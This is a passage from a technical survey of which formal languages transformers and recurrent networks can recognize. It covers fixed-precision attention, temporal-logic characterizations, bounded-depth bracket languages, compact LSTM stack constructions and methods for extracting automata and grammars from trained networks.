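The bound on non-zero weights assumes that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the hardware computes the denominator in bfloat16, one term at a time. If every term is 1, the denominator stops at 256, just like the counter, so no weight falls below 1/256 however long the string is. The language is still regular if the hardware always adds from left to right. There are only finitely many pairs of query and denominator, and for each pair the running sum takes finitely many values, so a DFA can track all these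 sums at once. But the proof no longer shows which regular languages such a transformer can recognize.

### A logic with only a past operator

Under their assumptions, Li and Cotterell determined the class of languages exactly. They describe it with a fragment of linear temporal logic, in which a formula is true or false at each position of a string. A formula can test the symbol at a position, combine conditions with "and" and "not", and use one further operator, P. The formula Pφ is true at a position if φ is true at some earlier position. The formula for the whole string is evaluated just past its end. Two examples:

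- P(b and not P(true)) describes the strings that begin with b, because it requires a b with nothing before it.
- P(b and P(a)) describes the strings that contain an a and, somewhere later, a b.

These languages are also the ones recognized by DFAs that never return to a state after leaving it, though they may stay in a state for any number of symbols. The DFA for "begins with b" leaves its start state on the first symbol and then stays in either an accepting or a rejecting state. "Ends with b" is outside the class because its smallest DFA switches back and forth between two states. The operator P can express that a b occurred, but not that it was the most recent symbol. Even balanced brackets of depth at most one are outside the class, because the DFA returns to its start state after every pair.

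For the equivalence to hold, a transformer must also be able to evaluate every formula of the logic. The obstacle is Pφ on a string where φ has been true more than N times, since the attention weights then vanish. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. In their example, N is 1:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ is true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer finds an earlier φ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
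| Mark: φ is true and the first layer found one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer finds an earlier mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one layer finds something | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer is wrong at positions 4 and 5, which have two earlier positions where φ is true. There are never more than N marks, because the first layer finds nothing once φ has been true more than N times. The second layer's weights therefore never vanish, and the last row is correct everywhere.

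### Experiments with global attention

Li and Cotterell trained five-layer transformers without positional encodings on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They ran each task 15 times, with five random seeds and three learning rates, and counted a language as learned only if at least one run reached 100% accuracy. The table gives the best run's accuracy, in percent, for some of the languages.

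| Language | In the class? | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with b | yes | 100 |
| Contains an a | yes | 100 |
| Contains an a and later a b | yes | 100 |
| Ends with b | no | 64.8 |
| Contains ab as a block | no | 62.1 |
| Brackets of depth one or less | no | 87.7 |
| Brackets of depth two or less | no | 83.4 |
| Parity | no | 52.1 |
| aⁿbⁿ | no | 83.3 |

LSTMs reached 100% on every language in at least one run, so the training data were sufficient.

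The results match the theory on every language, but rounding to zero cannot explain the failures. The transformers used 32-bit numbers, and Li and Cotterell point out that at 500 symbols no weight in a uniform average is small enough to round to zero. The theorem also does not rule out success at these lengths, since every finite set of strings is in the class. A DFA can recognize such a set by branching at each symbol like a tree, so that it never returns to a state. The failures are therefore evidence about what transformers learn in training rather than what they can compute with 32-bit arithmetic.

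The test on aⁿbⁿ was also unusually strict, because every string outside the language was missing exactly one a or one b. Even the transformer of Zetzsche and colleagues that compared two counts almost exactly would have failed by Li and Cotterell's standard, although counting describes its behaviour much better than a DFA that never returns to a state does.

In a second experiment, which is relevant to extraction, Li and Cotterell trained transformers as language models on three regular languages and tried to read the DFA's current state from the hidden vectors with a linear classifier. The classifier separated the states cleanly for the two languages in the class. For the third, which is outside the class, the states overlapped, and even a nonlinear classifier could not separate them perfectly. Yet the best of these models predicted a permitted next symbol 98.3% of the time. High prediction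 accuracy therefore does not prove that a model tracks the states of the intended DFA.

### Masking and positions

The theorem assumes strict masking, in which each position attends only to earlier positions. Most transformers also let a position attend to itself, and Li and Cotterell proved that this makes them strictly weaker when they have no positional encodings. If a string begins with bb, the first two positions in such a transformer average over identical vectors and get identical results, so it can't distinguish the second b from the first and can't recognize the language of strings that begin with bb. In training, the best strictly masked model reached 100% on this language and the best ordinary one reached 95.8%.

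Positional encodings matter more, because they can make the language non-regular even at fixed precision. Suppose that a transformer receives sin(i) at position i, rounded to a fixed number of bits, and accepts a string if the value at its last position is positive. Over the single letter a, it accepts the strings whose length n has a positive sine. The signs of sin(1), sin(2), sin(3) and so on never settle into a repeating pattern, but a DFA that reads only a's must eventually repeat. The language is therefore not regular. (If the computer also stored i itself in a fixed format, i would eventually stop growing, and this example would become regular again.)

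Li and Cotterell show that a positional encoding at fixed precision amounts to adding tests on positions to the logic. They leave open which tests the common encodings provide. So fixed precision alone does not guarantee that a transformer's extraction target is a DFA.

### Adding local attention

Some transformers use local attention, in which each position attends only to a window of the last k symbols. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) extends the theorem to such models, again with strict masking and no positional encodings. A window of one symbol adds an operator Y to the logic, where Yφ is true at a position if φ is true at the position immediately before it.

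With only local attention and a window of one, a transformer recognizes exactly the languages in which acceptance depends only on the last k symbols, for some fixed k. Maass and Sontag found the same class of languages for networks with Gaussian noise. The transformer can now recognize "ends with b" but not "begins with b". A transformer with both local and global attention can recognize both, as well as some languages that neither kind of attention can handle alone, such as the strings containing the block ab and the brackets of depth at most one. It still cannot recognize the brackets of depth at most two.

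A window of one is more powerful than any larger window. A head with a window of two can detect that φ was true at one of the last two positions, but not which one. Larger windows can still reduce the number of layers, because a network with windows of one needs up to k layers to look k symbols back.

In experiments with the same training and test lengths as before, models that combined global attention with a window of one were perfect up to 500 symbols on all six languages in the larger class, but no model was perfect on the two languages outside it. Adding either of two common positional encodings to purely global models did not make them as capable as the combined ones. In small language models trained on Wikipedia articles, the combination also reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by between 11.5 and 69.7, depending on the positional encoding.

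### Fixed or log precision

Researchers disagree about which precision a theory should assume. Those who favor fixed precision argue that real computers have it. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* calls it the setting closest to real implementations, and derives an upper bound on the size of the automaton for any fixed-precision transformer. It translates the transformer into a temporal-logic formula and then the formula into an automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula.

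Kolaitis and Sengupta argue against modelling transformers with fixed precision. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer cannot attend evenly to ever longer strings. Its power then falls to that of AC⁰, the class of languages that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can recognize with "and", "or" and "not" gates. Such circuits cannot determine which of two symbols is more frequent. They think this makes the model less informative for distinguishing kinds of transformer, and they report that log precision is a common choice. With log precision, the upper limit is TC⁰, which adds majority gates.

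(AC⁰ is not a class of regular languages. It contains aⁿbⁿ, for example, because only one string of each even length belongs to that language and a circuit can simply compare the input with it.)

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, object to log precision for a different reason. Practical transformers round their numbers to 16 or even 8 bits, often with little loss of performance. Some earlier constructions with log precision depend on differences between attention scores that shrink as the input gets longer, and even rounding to 32 bits can break these constructions on short inputs. Brösamle and Eckstein keep the precision low and instead let the number and size of the layers grow with the logarithm of the maximum input length. They prove that such transformers can recognize any regular language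 up to that length, and calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for inputs of up to about 10³⁸ symbols.

They also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus through a step-by-step search, to test which resource matters in practice. The models failed once the written search became too long. Larger models handled longer searches, but increasing precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This is only one task, but it suggests that a shortage of bits does not limit trained transformers at realistic lengths. Their approach does not provide an extraction target, because it uses a different network for each maximum length and extraction starts from a single trained network.

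The right target for extraction depends on the purpose and the number format. Someone verifying a bfloat16 network against an attacker needs the exact DFA, because the attacker can easily send 257 opening brackets and 256 closing ones. With 32-bit numbers, the same attack takes more than 33 million symbols, which a simple length limit would block. On every string below that limit, one counter and a rejecting state describe the ideal LSTM exactly. The full DFA is also correct, but its more than 16 million states obscure the simple rule the network follows.

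### Finite context windows

Every deployed transformer also has a context window, a maximum input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention 256,000 tokens as an example. Only finitely many strings fit in a context window, so any model with one is finite-state whatever its precision, attention or positional encodings.

This proves very little, because it holds for any program with a limit on its input. A program that tests whether a number of up to 100 digits is prime is finite-state in the same sense. The argument also doesn't imply that the DFA is small. For a window of 256,000 symbols, the smallest DFA that is always correct has 128,002 states for one kind of bracket. For two kinds, it has 2¹²⁸⁰⁰¹ states, a number with more than 38,000 digits. So in practice, L* would still keep adding states.

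An operator can also change the window size. Doubling it roughly doubles the size of the first DFA and roughly squares the number of states in the second, without changing any of the model's weights. Such a DFA is a cover automaton whose length limit is the window size, so it does not specify what the model would do with longer strings.

Some systems go beyond a single window by writing a summary of their work and continuing from the summary alone. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a transformer used this way can simulate any Turing machine that stays within a given amount of memory. Only finitely many summaries fit into the window, so such a system is still finite-state in the way that every ordinary computer is.

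## Bounding the nesting depth

Fixed precision and finite context windows make many networks finite-state, but often with far too many states to be usable. An analyst can instead limit how deeply brackets may nest, even to three levels. Dyck-(k,m), the language of balanced strings with k kinds of bracket and at most m open at once, is regular, so L* with a correct teacher terminates on any network that accepts exactly this language. The language's DFA can still be enormous, and a trained network may make errors at depths well below the limit.

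### Counting the states

After a prefix that can still lead to a balanced string, only the stack matters, meaning the list of open brackets in order. Closing the brackets of one stack in reverse order completes that stack and no other, so different stacks are different behavioural states. One more state rejects strings that have closed the wrong bracket or gone too deep. There are kⁱ stacks with i brackets, so for k above 1 the smallest DFA has

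1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ + 1 = (kᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(k − 1) + 1

states. For k = 2 this gives 16 states at depth three and 512 at depth eight. With one kind of bracket, there is only one stack of each size, and the DFA has m + 2 states.

Counters need fewer states than stacks because they don't record the order in which different types of bracket were opened. If strings from k Dyck-1 languages are interleaved, as in the experiments of Suzgun and colleagues, and each counter can go up to B, the prefixes `([` and `[(` lead to the same state. There are (B + 1)ᵏ combinations of counts. A suffix that closes all the brackets for one combination doesn't do so for any other, so each combination needs its own state. With one more state for rejected prefixes, the smallest DFA has (B + 1)ᵏ + 1 states. More generally, a machine with q control states and k such counters has at most q(B + 1)ᵏ configurations.

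| Limit (m or B) | One kind of bracket | Two counters | Two kinds, properly nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 17 | 16 |
| 8 | 10 | 82 | 512 |
| 20 | 22 | 442 | 2,097,152 |

(The two counters have separate limits, so together they allow up to 2B open brackets.)

The work for L* grows faster than the number of states. A continuation can complete only one stack, because its unmatched closing brackets must mirror that stack exactly. Each column of the table therefore contains "yes" for at most one state. Every stack needs its own column to distinguish it from the rejecting state, whose row is all "no". With two kinds of bracket at depth eight, the table needs 511 columns and at least 2,049 rows, or about a million cells. At depth 15, it needs about 17 billion cells. With one kind of bracket, it needs only 189 cells at depth eight.

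### A stack laid out in a vector

A recurrent network can handle languages of bounded nesting depth with far fewer units than a DFA needs states. Hewitt and colleagues proved this in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* by showing how to store the stack in the hidden vector.

Their LSTM divides its memory cells into m slots, one for each level of nesting. The bottom of the stack is in slot 1. In the simplest version, each slot has k cells, one for each kind of bracket. On an opening bracket, the input gate opens only at the first free slot, so the network writes the bracket there, and the forget gate keeps everything else. On a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the top slot. The output gate lets only the top slot through, which tells the gates at the next step where the stack ends. With three slots, the string `([](` gives:

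| Symbol read | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | empty | empty | `(` from slot 1 |
| `[` | `(` | `[` | empty | `[` from slot 2 |
| `]` | `(` | empty | empty | `(` from slot 1 |
| `(` | `(` | `(` | empty | `(` from slot 2 |

The network then predicts which symbols may come next. It allows a closing bracket only if it matches the top slot, the end of the string only if the stack is empty, and an opening bracket only if slot m is free. The network's m slots therefore set the depth limit.

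A simple recurrent network has no gates and multiplies its hidden vector by the same matrix whatever symbol it reads, but pushing and popping must shift the stack in opposite directions. Hewitt and colleagues solve this with two copies of the stack, one for the result of a push and one for the result of a pop. One copy is always empty, so the network can read both and compute both results. The incoming symbol then adds a large negative number to every unit of the wrong copy, and the sigmoid turns these units into 0.

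These versions use mk units for the LSTM and 2mk for the simple network. Encoding the brackets in binary takes fewer units. Eight kinds of bracket need only three bits, but a linear readout for 001 responds just as strongly to 011, because both have a 1 in the last place. The construction therefore stores each code with its complement, so 001 becomes 001110 and 011 becomes 011100. Each code now has an overlap of 3 with itself and at most 2 with any other code, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. Including a few extra units per slot, the LSTM needs 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units, and the simple network needs twice as many.

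| Kinds of bracket | Depth | DFA states | LSTM units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 512 | 16 |
| 8 | 10 | about 1.2 billion | 80 |
| 128 | 5 | about 35 billion | 100 |
| 100,000 | 3 | about 10¹⁵ | 150 |

The gap arises because slots can vary independently. A DFA needs a separate state for every combination of slot contents, and a separate transition from each state for pushing a round bracket. The network uses the same mechanism to push a bracket whatever lies further down the stack.

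No recurrent network can do much better. The network has to distinguish the kᵐ full stacks, and d units of p bits each can take only 2ᵈᵖ values, so d must be at least m log₂ k / p. This bound holds however complicated the update is. *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs*, a blog post about the paper, concludes that the structure of a network's memory matters even when the network is finite-state.

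The construction assumes fixed precision and gates that reach exactly 0 and 1. To test whether training finds an equally compact solution, Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of the size their formula gives, with up to 128 kinds of bracket and depth limits of three and five. After 20 million training symbols, the error was below 0.01% on a test that included strings up to twice as long as those in training. With 128 kinds of bracket and a depth limit of five, 20 million symbols can cover at most 0.06% of the DFA's states, so the LSTM can't have learned the states one by one.

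However, the error measures only whether the LSTM predicts the right kind of closing bracket. It doesn't show whether the LSTM still predicts a sixth opening bracket when the limit is five. The experiment is good evidence for a stack-like memory, but not for a nesting limit of exactly m.

### Matching brackets with attention

A transformer has no running stack, so it has to find the matching bracket among the earlier symbols. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, gave two ways to do this. (They write D for the depth limit; here it is m.)

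The first construction recognizes Dyck-(k,m) with m + 1 layers. It uses hard attention, in which a head takes its value from the single highest-scoring position instead of averaging. In each of the first m layers, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on its left and on its right. If an opening bracket's right neighbour is a closing bracket of the same kind, the network marks both as matched. If the kinds differ, it marks an error. On `([][])`, the first layer matches the two square pairs and the second matches the round pair around them. The last layer checks that no errors or unmatched brackets remain. Each matching layer removes one level of nesting, so the number of layers limits the depth here.

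To find the nearest unmatched bracket on the left, the head gives position j the score j/n, where n is the length of the string, and subtracts 1 if the bracket at j already has a match. Unmatched brackets always score higher than matched ones, and the nearest unmatched bracket scores highest. The head that looks to the right works the same way, but a causal language model could not have such a head.

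The second construction is causal and needs only two layers for any m. It predicts which symbols may come next, as the LSTM does. As in the counting transformer described earlier, the first layer computes the depth d divided by the position i. The division is a nuisance, because the same depth gives different values at different positions. Yao and colleagues remove it with layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed size. From d/i and 1/i, the network computes the pair

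((m + 2 − d)/i, d/i).

Its direction depends only on the depth d, so after rescaling, each depth has its own fixed vector. For m = 2, the directions for depths 0, 1 and 2 are (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2).

In the second layer, each position attends to the most recent opening bracket at the same depth. After `([]`, for example, the depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the `(` at the start, so if a closing bracket comes next, it must be `)`. The attention score is the sum of three terms: a large multiple of the overlap between the two depth vectors, a bonus of 2 for opening brackets, and j/n to favour recent ones. Soft attention can approximate this choice of a single position if its scores are large enough.

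Both constructions use the position code i/n and a number of bits proportional to log n. Each transformer layer stores on the order of log k numbers for every symbol in the string, regardless of nesting depth, whereas the recurrent network needs on the order of m log k in total.

Trained transformers show a similar pattern. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) found that the second layer attends to the correct preceding symbol, and that a start symbol can stand for the empty stack. Yao and colleagues note that this pattern becomes less systematic as the nesting gets deeper.

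### Which assumptions make the difference

These constructions seem to conflict with Li and Cotterell's theorem that fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings can't recognize even brackets of depth one. Precision is an obvious possible explanation, since representing i/n takes more bits as strings get longer. Yao and colleagues also stated a theorem that hard attention needs growing precision to recognize brackets of depth two.

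That theorem is wrong. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives a construction that contradicts it and reports that a co-author of the earlier paper has confirmed that a lemma in the proof is false. The transformers in the 2023 paper need only causal attention, without positional encodings, and recognize exactly the star-free languages, which include Dyck-(k,m) for every k and m.

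This construction replaces i/n with a rule for ties. When several positions share the highest score, a head can select the rightmost one. To find the nearest unmatched bracket on the left, the head gives all unmatched brackets the same score and applies this rule. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) shows that if ties always go to the leftmost position, the transformer recognizes only the languages in Li and Cotterell's class, and again cannot recognize brackets of depth one.

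| Construction or theorem | Attention | How it finds the most recent bracket | Precision | Limited-depth brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, m + 1 layers | hard, both directions | i/n | log n | yes |
| Yao and colleagues, two layers | soft, causal | i/n | log n | yes |
| Yang and colleagues | hard, causal | ties go right | fixed | yes |
| *Unique Hard Attention* | hard, causal | it can't, as ties go left | fixed | no |
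| Li and Cotterell | soft, causal | it can't | fixed | no |

So the answer depends on whether we assume that attention can single out the most recent position of a given kind. With only one kind of bracket, a transformer can count instead of finding that position, if it doesn't round the sums inside attention. To bound the depth, the C-RASP program for Dyck-1 needs only one more comparison, which checks that the number of unclosed brackets never exceeds m.

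These results don't establish what training produces. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested the predictions of seven theories against trained transformers. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy, because predictions of easiness often rely on hand-built constructions that training may never find.

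The experiments on brackets fit this. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 700 symbols with eight kinds of bracket and a depth limit of ten. All models with at least two layers were almost perfect at these lengths. On strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols, only those that encoded position i as the single number i/6000 stayed almost perfect. Those that used the two usual position codes, learned vectors and sine waves, did not generalize.

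In a comparison with up to 128 kinds of bracket and depth 15, the transformers scored above 94% on the longer strings in every language, while LSTMs fell below 80% on the three hardest. The comparison favoured the transformers because it allowed at most 50 units per layer, and Hewitt and colleagues' construction would use 200 to 300 for those three languages.

### Is depth a good extraction target?

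In "The keys that the guard carries are old", one clause sits in the middle of another and separates "keys" from its verb. Hewitt and colleagues cite corpus studies in which such nesting rarely goes deeper than three levels. A DFA with 16 states could handle three levels if it only had to match singular or plural. Software often limits nesting depth explicitly. By default, for instance, PHP's JSON parser rejects anything nested more than 512 levels deep.

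A simple filter in front of the network can enforce this limit by counting open brackets and rejecting any string nested deeper than m, however many kinds of bracket there are. The extraction target is then the language of the filter and the network together, and the teacher answers "no" to every deeper string without running the network. If the network handles brackets correctly up to depth m, this target is Dyck-(k,m). A proof about its DFA then applies to the whole deployed system.

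But the DFA can be very large even when the limit is shallow. JSON has two kinds of bracket, so a DFA for 512 levels needs more than 10¹⁵⁴ states. Limiting the depth also makes the language regular only if the network tracks nothing else without bound. A network that also compares the number of a's and b's between the brackets recognizes a non-regular language even at depth one.

The analyst chooses m, so the size of the DFA may reflect that choice rather than the network. This is harmless if the filter enforces m or the application requires it, because m is then a fact about the system. But if the analyst simply stops at m = 8, reporting that the network "has ten states" is misleading. The DFA is then an approximation like those described earlier, and the analyst should state m alongside it.

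A more serious problem is that networks may not fail at a fixed depth. The drifting cell from earlier gains 0.01 with every matched pair and accepts only within 0.49 of zero. It accepts 40 pairs nested 40 deep, but rejects 50 pairs in a row, `()()()…`, which have depth one. A depth limit would not capture this network's errors, because they depend on length.

Real networks can also fail when the nesting gets no deeper. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, two of the three position encodings failed on longer strings, although the depth limit stayed at ten. Li and Cotterell's transformers failed on long strings of depth one, and Weiss and colleagues' GRU stopped following its bracket pattern on a string no deeper than its training examples.

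The analyst can limit length as well as depth and test the two separately. For each depth d, the test strings consist of d − 1 opening brackets, a growing number of `()` pairs, and the matching closing brackets. The analyst then checks whether the network can still distinguish each string from the same string without its last bracket. If it fails on long, shallow strings but not on short, deep ones, depth is the wrong limit.

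The DFA also doesn't show that one rule produces all the levels. With two kinds of bracket, going from depth eight to nine doubles the DFA from 512 to 1,024 states. For the same increase in depth, the LSTM of Hewitt and colleagues needs two more units, the first construction of Yao and colleagues needs one more copy of the same layer, and the counting program for a single kind of bracket needs a different constant. Someone who reads only the DFA for depth eight can't tell whether the network has memorized eight separate levels or would handle depth nine in the same way.

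With one kind of bracket, this matters little, because a reader can see the repeating chain in a ten-state diagram and guess the rest. With two kinds, the diagram is a tree with 256 stacks at its deepest level, and few readers would find the rule in it. An analyst can use the DFA only for automatic checks and give readers a short description, such as "a stack with at most eight entries", which isn't itself a finite automaton.

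## Learning grammars, counter machines and weighted automata instead

An analyst who wants "a stack" as the answer, with no limit on its size, can learn a machine that has a stack or a counter of its own. The network may then have infinitely many behavioural states, but the learner can finish only if something else about the language is finite. What that is depends on the kind of machine:

| Machine | What has to be finite | For one kind of bracket |
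|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule set | the rules that turn one L* hypothesis into the next | two rules |
| Visibly pushdown grammar | the classes of trees that encode the strings | two classes |
| One-counter automaton | the part of the state diagram before it repeats | one state per level, repeating from depth one |
| Weighted automaton | the rank of a table of the network's output values | rank 2, for the number of unclosed brackets |

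Each kind of machine covers only some languages, and a learner looks for a machine of its own kind whatever the network does.

### The rule behind the hypotheses

Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the successive automata that L* proposes for a network as better and better approximations of a non-regular language, and look for the rule that produces each automaton from the one before it.

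Their building blocks are patterns, which are small DFAs with one start state and one exit state. Merging the exit state of one pattern with the start state of another gives a larger pattern. The merged state is called the join state, and later rules may insert further patterns there.

For aⁿbⁿ, the basic pattern reads an a and then a b. Leaving out the dead state, the first three DFAs are:

- A₁ goes from state 0 to state 1 on a, and from 1 to the accepting state 2 on b. It accepts only ab, and its join state is 1.
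- A₂ adds a second copy of the pattern at state 1, which leads to state 3 on a and then to state 4 on b. State 4 also gets a copy of state 1's b-transition, so another b leads to state 2. A₂ accepts ab and aabb.
- A₃ adds a third copy at state 3, the join state of the second copy. It goes to state 5 on a and to state 6 on b, and from there another b leads to state 4. A₃ also accepts aaabbb.

The algorithm walks through A₁ and A₂ in parallel and marks every state and transition that exists only in A₂. These make up the new pattern, which starts at state 1. It then looks for the older pattern that has state 1 as its join state, and there is never more than one. The comparison of A₂ with A₃ gives the same result, so two rules describe the whole sequence: start with ab, and insert ab at the join state of any ab. Yellin and Weiss translate such rules into a context-free grammar, here

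S → Z,  Z → ab,  Z → aZb.

The grammar generates aⁿbⁿ for every n ≥ 1, whereas Aᵢ generates it only up to n = i. If a sequence of DFAs has a smallest rule set that generates it, the algorithm provably finds that rule set.

With real networks, the first few hypotheses are often completely wrong, L* sometimes adds several patterns at once, and the network makes errors of its own. Yellin and Weiss therefore count how often each pattern appears as the newly added piece and discard any that appears only once, on the assumption that errors are fairly random and rarely repeat.

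They tested the method on 15 languages. For each language, they trained a two-layer LSTM with ten hidden dimensions as a language model on strings sampled from a grammar. They then turned the LSTM into an acceptor by setting a threshold on each symbol's probability, and ran L* on it for up to 1,000 seconds.

| Languages | Correct grammar | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the form XⁿYⁿ, where X and Y may be longer expressions | 4 | 0 | 2 |
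| Dyck-2, Dyck-3, Dyck-4 and two languages with longer brackets | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Four variations, with restricted nesting or extra symbols | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four failures involved alternatives of more than one symbol, such as "ab or cd". L* added one alternative in one hypothesis and the other in the next, and the algorithm could not combine the two steps into a single rule. In the fourth case, the extracted DFAs required a letter d between every pair of brackets, so the grammar did too.

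The partly correct grammar was for Dyck-3. Some combinations of brackets had not appeared often enough, and one wrong pattern passed the filter because it had appeared twice. Requiring three appearances removed the wrong pattern. But the same requirement would have left no grammar for Dyck-1 with extra letters. Its correct grammar, which allows unlimited nesting, came from the only pattern that passed the original filter, and that pattern had appeared exactly twice.

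### What justifies going deeper than the network?

In this experiment, Yellin and Weiss judged a grammar "correct" if, by inspection, it matched the one that generated the training strings, whether or not it matched the network. They want a grammar that generalizes to unlimited depth, which they note a recurrent network with fixed precision can't do. The grammar may then be a better recognizer than the network, and they suggest using it to help the network classify deeply nested strings.

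This is a drawback for someone who wants to verify the network. The bfloat16 LSTM described earlier, whose counter stops at 256, produces the same early hypotheses as an ideal counter. The algorithm would so return the grammar of balanced brackets, which does not show the limit.

A finite series of hypotheses can't justify continuing the series forever, but knowledge from elsewhere might. If the analyst knows that the training strings came from a grammar and wants to recover it, a simple rule that explains a dozen hypotheses is a good guess. If the analyst inspects an LSTM and finds a cell with saturated gates that adds 1 for each a, the analyst has reason to expect level 16 to work like level 15, up to the limit set by the number format. With neither kind of knowledge, the analyst can still run the network at increasing depths and report the grammar along with the depth at which the network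 first disagrees with it.

### Trees instead of strings

Visibly pushdown grammars describe nested languages in which each symbol has a fixed effect on a stack. Opening symbols push, closing symbols pop, and all others leave the stack unchanged. The learner usually has to know in advance which symbols push and which pop, but *V-Star* (Jia and Tan, 2024) infers this from sample inputs such as XML documents.

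If a learner knows where each bracket closes, it can turn a string into a tree. Write a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. Each a becomes a node with two branches, one for the string inside the pair and one for the matching b. Each b has a single branch for whatever follows it, and □ stands for the empty string. da Silva and Yovine give the example of aabb, which becomes

a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)).

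A tree automaton works from the leaves up and gives each node a state that depends only on its label and on the states of its branches. Three rules are enough for balanced brackets:

- □ gets the state "balanced".
- b gets the state "closing" if its branch is "balanced".
- a gets the state "balanced" if its branches are "balanced" and "closing", in that order.

Any other combination is dead, and the automaton accepts if the top node is "balanced". The same two states work at every depth, because the height of the tree records the depth. A version of L* for trees can learn this automaton. It treats two trees as equivalent if swapping one for the other inside a larger tree never changes whether the larger tree is accepted. Given a correct teacher, it terminates if there are finitely many equivalence classes.

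Muškardin and Burgstaller (2025) do not use trees in *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars*. They discard all badly nested examples, tag each closing symbol with the opening symbol it matches, and give the result to an ordinary DFA learner. Tagging does not make every visibly pushdown language regular, although they argue that it does. Suppose that the letter before each opening bracket, `x` or `y`, must also follow the matching closing bracket, as in `x(y()y)x`. After n opening brackets there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of letters, each of which needs a different ending, and the tags are the same for all of them. A stack that stores the letters can handle this language, and so can a tree automaton.

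In *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021) applied tree learning to recurrent networks. They looked for counterexamples by random sampling and by using A*, a guided search algorithm, to explore the network's hidden states. da Silva and Yovine replaced this step with a PAC (probably approximately correct) check on random trees. Their version needs only the network's accept-or-reject answers, so it also works on transformers.

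### Strings that no such grammar accepts

The learner assembles trees from smaller pieces, and many of the results don't encode any string properly. Every tree still spells out a string if one reads its labels from the top down and from left to right. There are three cases:

| Tree | String | Why it matters | Answer from Barbot and colleagues | Answer from da Silva and Yovine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
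| a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)) | aabb | proper encoding | the network's | the network's |
| a(□, a(□, b(b(□)))) | aabb | duplicate of the tree above | no | no |
| a(a(□, b(□)), □) | aab | unbalanced string | no | the network's |

The last row matters because these grammars generate only strings whose brackets match. If the network accepts aab, none of them describes it.

On 15 artificial targets that such grammars do describe, da Silva and Yovine asked about unbalanced strings 24,228 times and never received a "yes". The Dyck-1 transformer described earlier was different. Even during the older method's short run, the learner came across 78 trees with unbalanced strings, and the transformer would have accepted 33 of them. The older method ended with a tree automaton of 2 states, the new one with 53 states and 259 transitions. The wrongly accepted strings were split fairly evenly between those with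 too many opening brackets and those with too many closing ones. (This transformer reads in both directions. A causal one from the same source rejected every non-empty string in the sample, so it offered nothing to compare.)

The 53 states are more useful as a warning than as a description. da Silva and Yovine state that their learner terminates if some tree automaton generates the network's language, but their rule for duplicates can prevent it from terminating. Suppose a network accepts every string, a language for which a DFA needs one state. Some trees, like the duplicate in the table, have a chain of n a's above a chain of m b's, where n is at least 2. If n and m differ, the string is unbalanced, the network accepts it and the answer is "yes". If they are equal, the tree is a duplicate and the answer is "no". The learner therefore has to compare n with m, which no tree automaton can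 do for all n, so with a correct teacher it would add states forever.

In the experiment with this target, the learner stopped at 21 states because the sampling check found no further errors. The transformer's count of 53 states probably also depends more on when the check stopped finding errors than on the transformer itself.

### One-counter automata

A one-counter automaton is a counter machine whose single counter changes by at most 1 per symbol and never goes below 0. The change may also depend on the current state and on whether the counter is at 0, unlike in the simple machines described earlier. Such an automaton can therefore recognize aⁿbaⁿ, which no visibly pushdown grammar can generate.

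A one-counter automaton can have infinitely many behavioural states, but they have a repeating structure. Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet (2021), in *Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata*, build on a result by Neider and Löding for the simpler case in which the symbol alone determines the change to the counter. When the behavioural states that can still lead to acceptance are sorted into levels by counter value, each level has at most as many states as the automaton, and from some level on, the transitions repeat with a fixed period. A learner can therefore learn DFAs for increasing counter limits, as L* does on brackets, until it finds the repeating block and turns it into a loop that changes the counter.

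For the general case, Bruyère and colleagues need a teacher that answers four kinds of question. Besides membership and equivalence queries, the learner may ask whether a DFA is correct as long as the counter stays at or below some limit, and what the counter's value is after a given string. They call this teacher a gray box because it reveals part of its internal state.

The repeating block can be very long. *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith, 2025) gives the example of strings aⁿpᵢbⁿ⁻¹a, where pᵢ is a single symbol and n must be divisible by the prime i. With the primes 2 and 3, the block has 12 states. Each further prime multiplies the block's length but adds only one small cycle of states to the automaton. Methods that run until the block repeats therefore take exponential time in the worst case.

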